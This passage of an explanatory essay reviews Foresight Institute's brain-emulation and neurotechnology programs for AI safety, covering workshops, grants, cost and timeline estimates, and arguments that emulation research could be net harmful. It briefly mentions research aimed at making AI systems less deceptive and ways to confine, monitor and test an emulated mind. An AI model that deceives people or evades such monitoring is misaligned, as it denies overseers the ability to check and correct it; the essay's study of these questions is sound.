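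| Lo-fi emulation of a human | $1 billion to $2 billion | 7 years |
| BCIs | Over $1 billion | Over 5 years |
| Prosocial AI | $1 million for initial work | 3 years |

Rao called the figures ballpark estimates and noted that participants did not all agree on them. Some of the estimates also conflict. In its own proposal, the lo-fi group allowed 20 years for a comprehensive model of a human, almost three times the joint estimate, but put the cost of mouse studies at only $5 million to $10 million.

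The $1 million for the prosocial route would pay for a benchmark and some simulated agents, while the billions for detailed emulation are supposed to produce a working copy of a human. The estimates therefore don't show which route would reduce the risk from AI most cheaply.

The groups mostly proposed projects smaller than the full routes. The detailed-emulation group wanted a functional mouse connectome, costing $30 million to $400 million, that could help with drug development. They considered their approach safer than lo-fi emulation but thought combining the two could help. The lo-fi group wanted to find out how finely researchers must record a brain to model it well, which would be useful to know before anyone spends billions on recordings.

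Participants also worried that several of these approaches would speed up unsafe AGI. People with enhanced intelligence could build it faster, and so could developers who learned from research on brain-like AI. The old objection to emulation research now applied to some of the alternatives too.

### LabWeek in Healdsburg

Less than three weeks later, Foresight took the subject to a broader audience at LabWeek Field Building, which Protocol Labs (2024) announced as a "decentralized conference" in Healdsburg, California, from 10 to 16 June. It took place inside Edge Esmeralda, a temporary city run by Edge City. Protocol Labs started the event and Foresight curated it, according to Foresight's invitation. Besides neurotechnology, the main tracks covered longevity, virtual reality, and cooperation between humans and AI.

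Edge City's *Neurotech & AI Day 1* (2024) linked the neurotechnology track to AI safety, arguing that neurotechnology needed to advance quickly because AGI seemed to be getting closer and neurotechnology might offer a safer way to develop it. BCIs and emulation might also enhance human abilities and help people cooperate with machines, it said. The organizers did not explain how any of this would happen. They wanted participants to work out which neurotechnologies could be advanced safely in the near term, an example challenge listed in the track's outline, *Neurotech, WBE, BCI*.

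The opening afternoon was more practical. Sumner Norman spoke about the history and future of neurotechnology, and Andrew Payne of the brain-mapping organization E11 Bio spoke about mapping whole mammalian brains. Adam Marblestone spoke about focused research organizations, nonprofit start-ups that build tools a whole field needs. None of the talks had AI in its title. For the closing session on 15 June, the organizers planned to use a language model to turn the week's talks and notes into proposals for companies, prizes and research organizations. Participants would then rate the proposals. About twenty people attended, according to *LabWeek Closing Session*.

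The announcement and the invitation do not name de Kerhuelvez as an organizer, and the fact that LabWeek probably suited their interests is not evidence that they ran it. Its wider program included governance and decentralized science, and its confirmed speakers included Bach and De Filippi.

There is better evidence that they took part in DeSci Bangkok, a meeting on 10 November 2024 about using blockchain tools in scientific research. Foresight Institute (2024) reported in a newsletter that de Kerhuelvez and a colleague, Aleksandra Smilek, took part for Foresight alongside Benet and Mitelut. Some presentations covered neurotechnology, but the meeting was mainly about how to organize science.

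### A change of emphasis in 2025

Foresight held its next neurotechnology workshop in San Francisco in October 2025, with 60 participants planned. The workshop's title included "BCI, WBE & AGI" where the previous one had "for Safe AI". Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* (2025) puts medical treatments, insights into consciousness and human flourishing ahead of AI safety. It suggests that neurotechnology might give people tools to "better collaborate or compete with AI systems" or offer insights into building more human-like AGI, and it no longer presents aligned software minds as the goal.

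The first of those aims is easier to reach than emulation, because a device that helps someone work with an AI doesn't have to reproduce a mind. Building more human-like AGI is a stranger aim for people worried about AGI. It is close to neuromorphic AI, the outcome that critics of emulation research fear most.

The guests had changed too, and included people from the BCI companies Neuralink, Synchron and Paradromics and researchers from Google and Anthropic. Foresight Institute lists eighteen talk titles, and only "NeuroAI for AI Safety: Opportunities & Roadblocks" mentions safety. The others cover subjects such as brain mapping, neural implants and large AI models of the brain. Neither Sandberg nor de Kerhuelvez is on the list of presenters and participants.

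There is no sign of a 2026 edition. In October 2026, the only upcoming workshop listed on *Neurotechnology*, Foresight Institute's main page on the field, was about AI for science.

### What Foresight's grants have paid for

Foresight launched its AI safety grants in August 2023, after the Oxfordshire workshop. It planned to give out about $1 million a year for work on neurotechnology, computer security, and safe interaction among many AI systems. Foresight also welcomed projects investigating why one of these subjects might not be worth pursuing, which is unusual and to its credit.

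The first ten projects across all three subjects received $440,000. Foresight Institute appealed for more money on the funding site Manifund, writing that it had found another twelve applications worth supporting but could not afford to fund them. Niamh Peren and Beatrice Erkers co-directed the program. Peren was still a co-director in November 2024, according to Devcon's speaker biography, *niamh*.

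The program then grew quickly. Foresight distributed $1.5 million in 2024. Late that year, Foresight Institute's *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants* gave an annual budget of $1.5 million to $2 million and described the neurotechnology category as "Neurotech to integrate with or compete against AGI". By July 2025 the annual budget was $5 million, according to Foresight Institute's *New AI grantees, important deadlines, AI x Bio talks*. These totals cover every subject, so neurotechnology received only part of the money.

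Several neurotechnology grants address problems that speakers had raised at the workshops. One, which Foresight Institute describes as seed funding for a much larger project, went toward measuring how every neuron in the worm *C. elegans* responds to its inputs. Researchers would control the neurons as well as watch them, to learn which neurons influence which, not only which are active at the same time. Philip Shiu of Eon Systems received a grant to work on the translation problem. His team planned to grow islands of only about 25 mammalian neurons, record their activity, map their connections and proteins, and then try to predict the activity from the map. The team could check its predictions against the recordings.

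Other grants supported Mitelut's lo-fi models of rodents, Collins's X-ray imaging, and silicon nanoparticles that would let microscopes image deeper into a living brain. Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey received money to simulate the growth of a whole brain from a single precursor cell. This would be a new way to build a brain model, but it is hard to see how it could copy a particular person, because a person's memories and many of their values come from experience.

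One grant went to "self-other overlap", which needs no brain data. Researchers would train an AI system so that its internal activity is similar when it reasons about itself and about others. They hoped to make deception less likely, presumably because a system that deceives somebody has to treat that person's beliefs differently from its own. Another grant funded a review of whether BCIs could help humans supervise advanced AI within five years.

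The most visible results so far are publications, including the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and a paper by Bauer and colleagues on a method for calibrating models of how neurons grow. Schons and Freeman, two of the report's authors, are among the grantees in Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*. Both publications contribute to neuroscience, but neither has made an AI system safer. Foresight acknowledged in its Manifund appeal that even if the projects succeeded, the program could fail because its chosen subjects turned out not to matter for AI safety.

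Foresight's largest plans for emulation have been slower to appear. At the time of the Berkeley workshop, it proposed a $20 million program of fast grants and a grand prize, and Peren was still presenting the plan in November 2024. It also announced a $1 million prize for a lo-fi emulation of a mouse, with details to follow in the coming months. The Berkeley participants had estimated that such an emulation would cost at least $20 million, though the lo-fi group put the cost at $5 million to $10 million. A team would therefore need other funding to build the emulation before it could win the prize.

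Foresight's call for proposals due 31 October 2026 includes lo-fi emulation but not the prize. Grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000. Foresight Institute's *III. AI-first science* still presents emulation as a possible alternative to misaligned AI, and applicants must explain how their work would reduce existential risk within short timelines. But Foresight now groups emulation with nanotechnology and life extension in a category that its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* describes as "the work a good AI transition makes possible". In 2023 Foresight hoped that emulation would help make the transition safe, whereas the new category suggests that emulation may have to wait until the transition has gone well.

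### Shift Grants and d/acc

Shift Grants are a separate program, which de Kerhuelvez says they started with Edge City. They support "d/acc", an idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, Owocki and Schmachtenberger (2026) explain the core idea as speeding up defensive technologies rather than everything. This is close to differential technology development, but it also aims to keep power widely spread.

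De Kerhuelvez writes on their Foresight Institute profile that they want the program to eventually become a science and technology department within "pop-up" cities. They describe the underlying goal as better ways for people to coordinate research.

Neurotechnology is one of six fields listed in SHIFT Grants' *Interest Form*, alongside biosecurity, cyber defense, information resilience, physical resilience and social technology. The form doesn't specify which neurotechnologies count as defensive, and there is no evidence that SHIFT Grants has funded any neurotechnology projects. The program began with just over $200,000. OSV's *A couple of fellowship/grant opportunities* (2025) lists grants of $5,000 to $15,000 for small projects and $20,000 to $40,000 for larger ones. At those sizes, the first $200,000 would cover 5 to 40 grants across all six fields.

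## Whether brain emulation could arrive in time and make AI safer

Foresight's strategy can work only if AGI is not extremely close, money and effort can greatly speed up emulation, and the speed-up does not create other dangers. Emulation research made real progress in 2025 and 2026, but AI advanced faster.

### When AGI and emulation might arrive

Forecasts for AGI still differ by decades. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates, but for a broader milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median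 forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records.

Schons (2026) guessed in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the first human emulation might arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He called this optimistic and thought it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation "a few decades away".

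AGI will probably arrive about twenty years before emulation if Legg is right, but the two might arrive at about the same time if the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right and emulation goes well. However, AI could become dangerous before it beats top professionals at everything. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would not preserve any particular person's values, which is a problem for Foresight's argument. Schons began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risk from AI, but is now less sure that emulation would do so, because AI is developing so fast.

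Today's largest brain map covers a male fruit fly's entire brain and central nervous system. Google Research, which made the map with the Janelia research campus and others, announced it in September 2026 in *A connectomics milestone*. It includes more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system and developers are using it* (2026). A human brain has about half a million times as many.

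The map includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can connect a simulated brain to a simulated body. People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The program that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had learned a single track and made little use of what the fly saw.

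Modelers still have to estimate what a connectome leaves out, such as the strength and speed of each synapse. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in a fly brain model the same settings and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they fed the model a sugar signal, its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But they had silenced most of the model, and it could not fly, learn or court.

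It is impressive that such a crude method works at all. It may work less well in mammals because learning matters more in the mammalian cortex than in the fly brain. Wiring varies little between flies and determines much of what their brains do.

In March 2026, a co-founder of Shiu's company, Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly, and the chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded one, according to Carboncopies. The company had connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a simulated body, The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Neuroscientists asked how the brain controlled the body when the model seemed to lack a spinal cord, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to the company, had warned it not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence", as quoted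 in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and credits other groups' connectome and models.

Even the worm *C. elegans* has been hard to emulate. The best recordings cover about half of its neurons while it is held still and less than a third while it crawls, because it twists too much for software to follow. The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, can move like a worm but cannot learn, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong.

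### What money and AI tools can speed up

Brain mapping is getting cheaper quickly. In 2023, a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and correcting the traced neurons by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in his essay he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions".

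His optimism rests partly on two ways of reducing the correction work. PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold by checking whether a traced neuron has a biologically plausible shape. E11 Bio makes neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one a combination of proteins that works as a colored barcode. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 gives roughly $90 million to $260 million, so the higher of Schons's two figures is easier to believe unless the barcodes save a lot more.

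Schons expects the first human connectome to cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, so his forecast of tens of billions for a whole human brain emulation depends on those prices falling sharply. New funding is much smaller. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome.

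Recording living brains is harder to speed up than mapping dead ones. No method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Microscopes can measure about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, for a total of 20 million measurements a second. Schons estimates that recording a whole mouse brain would take 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many, and a human brain about 17 trillion. Researchers therefore hope to infer a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, but nobody can do this reliably yet.

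Learning is even harder to emulate. Most brain models have fixed connections, so they might act plausibly for seconds or minutes but cannot form new memories. To model learning, researchers need to know how synapses change over hours and days, but the microscopes that show synapses clearly enough require dead tissue, so researchers can image each synapse only once.

One way around this is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and preserve different samples at different times. The LessWrong memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements an emulation would need.

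These details affect safety as well as realism. Antidepressants, stress and lack of sleep change how people learn or feel by changing the brain's chemistry. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might start out like the original person and gradually become someone else.

AI will not remove all the delays, because cells take time to grow. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that if AGI arrived tomorrow, working out the learning rules would still take 3 to 12 months, testing the method on mice 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human another 2 to 4 months. Done one after another, these steps would take 7 to 20 months. That is fast for neuroscience, but the first AGI would be running the whole time.

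The memo also asks what spending more on emulation before AGI would achieve. It assumes that emulations would matter only if the world paused AI development for long enough to build one. If the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and an emulation takes T months, then finishing Δ months sooner helps only when the pause would have collapsed during those Δ months. For a small Δ, the chance of that is about:

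hΔ × e^(−hT)

This is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The memo estimates that spending $100 million now would shorten a 12-month project by about 0.3 months, which gives at most 0.9%. It uses 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. It then multiplies this by a 1% chance that the world agrees to a pause and emulations turn out to be useful, and by a 10-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time. The result is a reduction in existential risk of about three in a million.

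Most of these inputs are guesses, and the author calls the calculation "deliberately very stylized". It assumes that AGI comes first, so that AI can redo most of the earlier work, which means it doesn't test Foresight's original hope that emulation would arrive before AGI. But if AGI does come first, the calculation gives good reason to doubt that early spending on emulation is worth much for safety.

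### The danger of half-finished emulations

Even if money could speed up emulation, it might speed up AI more. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers will understand some parts of an emulation (neurons, circuits, learning rules and so on) long before others. Anyone who can copy a whole brain could have copied a piece of cortex earlier. An AI developer could enlarge that piece and train it to be useful before anyone could copy the parts that make people kind.

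Machine learning makes this problem worse. Researchers might fill gaps in their knowledge by training parts of the model until it works, but it is much easier to train something to be capable than to make it human in the right ways. The result could act like a person for 30 seconds and then behave less and less like one as its artificial learning rules took over. According to the post, a project would probably not be able to keep its partial results secret long enough to finish.

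In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) compared three routes to AGI: building it from scratch, borrowing principles from the brain (neuromorphic AGI), and emulating a particular person. He expected safety to follow a J-shaped curve as AI became more like a human brain, falling from AGI built from scratch to neuromorphic AGI, then rising to its highest point with emulation. He thought neuromorphic AGI would be the least safe because it would be messier and harder to align than AGI built from scratch, but would lack the compassion that an emulation might inherit.

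The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that AGI built from scratch might be the better first step. It would eventually be more powerful than emulations, so humanity would have to survive its arrival anyway, and building emulations first would add another risky transition. Eth replied that emulations could make the later transition safer. They would think faster than biological humans, people could choose especially ethical volunteers to emulate, and psychologists would know how to look for antisocial tendencies. He also thought an unsafe emulation would be easier to stop, because a messy human brain would be hard to improve quickly.

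Eth wanted to speed up emulation only in ways that helped it more than neuromorphic AGI. He favored nanoscale probes that could monitor individual synapses in a living brain, but the recent breakthroughs have mostly been in mapping dead tissue. Eth also thought a simulation of a generic human brain would fall somewhere between neuromorphic AGI and emulation. Schons expects that kind of model first, so the first "human" emulation could fall well short of the kind considered safe.

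One advantage Eth saw in copying a brain over building AGI from scratch has since disappeared. Eth thought it would be extremely hard to explain values such as fairness to a machine, but language models have learned a great deal about human values from text, although this doesn't make them act on those values.

People who replied to the net-harm post suggested starting with small animals, since an emulated mouse would not take over the world. The post's author answered that somebody else could scale up the emulated mouse's cortex. Others said that AI companies were progressing rapidly anyway, so a few leaked ideas would hardly matter. The author reasonably replied that people who want emulations to rescue humanity must think a human brain can do something important that AI can't, and emulation researchers would be putting that ability into a computer.

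One commenter gave a more successful reply by separating mapping from emulation. The commenter argued that thousands of studies have already examined the cortex, which does most of the learning, so a full connectome would add little about it that AI developers could use. It would add much more about what the commenter called the "Steering Subsystem", the parts of the brain behind innate drives such as loneliness and perhaps compassion. This system has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers characterize about ten a year. At that rate, characterizing them all would take centuries, but a connectome could show researchers which groups to study first. Understanding this system might help people design AI with better motives.

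This seems a good answer for mapping projects, but the commenter agreed with the post about organizations that aim at a true human emulation. The LessWrong memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day, so the danger is small while the research is small. It would grow if a project had enough money to get close to a human emulation, as Foresight's strategy requires.

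*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, by Mineault and colleagues, looks for ways to learn from the brain that don't require a finished emulation. People cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore without constantly hurting themselves and understand what others mean beyond their literal words. The paper considers training AI on brain data, inferring the goals that the brain's learning serves, and using neuroscientists' methods to study the inner workings of AI systems.

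This suits short timelines better because each project could be useful by itself. The net-harm objection still partly applies, since the roadmap also considers brain-inspired designs for AI, and a more robust system is usually more capable. Using neuroscience methods to inspect existing AI is safer in this respect than using the brain to design new AI.

### How far to trust a copied person

Even if emulation arrives first and works, the copy might not be trustworthy, because not all people are, and a perfect copy of a good person would be in a situation no human has faced. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that developers may understand a language model better than an emulation, because they can inspect the model and will have spent far more effort testing it. Eth's plan to choose ethical volunteers would help at first. But he acknowledged that in the economy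 Hanson forecasts, profit would probably matter more than ethics in deciding whom to copy, which adds to Avramidou's worry about drifting values.

The memo estimates that emulations would think about five times faster than people, a much smaller advantage than the 1,000 times that Eth, citing Hanson, said might be possible. The memo's figure is lower because a realistic model has to update every neuron for each 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all its chips must finish one step before starting the next. With 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the calculations alone would take about 11 microseconds per step, but running at ten times human speed would allow only 10 microseconds.

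At that size, an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, or $8,000 to $40,000 for each hour of human-equivalent work, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior professional. Better chips or simpler models could lower these costs, but the first emulations would probably be too slow and expensive to outthink AGI. This weakens the case for building them, though the same limits would also make them less able to run out of control.

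Making an emulation smarter could change its character more than ordinary drugs can change a person's, because it would alter the brain much more. One commenter on the net-harm post feared that enhanced emulations would become far more powerful than ordinary people and treat them badly, as powerful groups often have.

Another commenter proposed using many short-lived copies, each doing a small piece of work and passing it on. The net-harm post's author doubted this would work if each copy lasted 30 minutes, found it somewhat plausible at 5 or 10 hours, and thought a month would probably be enough. Models that cannot learn might last only minutes, so this approach still needs the learning rules that researchers don't have.

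It would also mean repeatedly creating a person and then switching them off. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that developers should avoid both building unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Avoiding both is very hard when a system deserves that consideration.

Before trusting an emulation, its operators would want to confine it, watch its thoughts, test it with staged temptations, and edit or stop it if something went wrong. These precautions are sensible with a dangerous machine but would seriously wrong an innocent person. Giving the emulation a person's privacy and freedom, though, would leave the operators with much less evidence that the copy was faithful.

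Consent solves part of this, because a volunteer could agree to both the scan, which would destroy the biological brain, and the tests afterwards. But the copy might change its mind once it was running, and a badly damaged copy might be unable to say that it had. If Seth is right that computers can't be conscious, the problem may disappear, but nobody can yet establish that. The ethical objection therefore stands, and it is strongest for the most faithful emulations, which the safety argument depends on.

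### Brain-computer interfaces without emulation

BCIs avoid several of these problems. They leave the person alive, don't require a complete brain map and could be useful before anyone understands how a whole brain works. Companies such as Neuralink already make them, so they have a better chance of arriving before AGI.

Today's implanted electrodes usually record at most about 1,000 of the brain's 86 billion neurons at once, and inserting them damages tissue. According to a commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the company Merge is working on ultrasound methods that might eventually detect single neurons throughout the brain. These methods would probably need gene therapy as well as better ultrasound.

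Access to more neurons would not by itself make anyone better at controlling AI. Eth discussed an arrangement in which a human supplies the wishes and a connected AI carries them out. The connected AI would have to wait for the human, while an unconnected AGI could act immediately. Supervision has the same limit, because a BCI might help someone take in information faster, but they would still need time to think about it. A BCI could be useful for a few important decisions where the AI can wait, but not for checking everything the AI does.

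The Berkeley participants worried that people made smarter by BCIs would also build AGI faster. One commenter expected the two effects to leave the world in much the same position. The net-harm post's author would accept some risk for a BCI that increased human intelligence, but did not see how to make one.

Training AI on people's brain reactions, as participants suggested in January 2023, is more modest than brain emulation and could start with existing equipment. It would help only if the recordings revealed something about people's values that researchers couldn't learn more easily by asking them.
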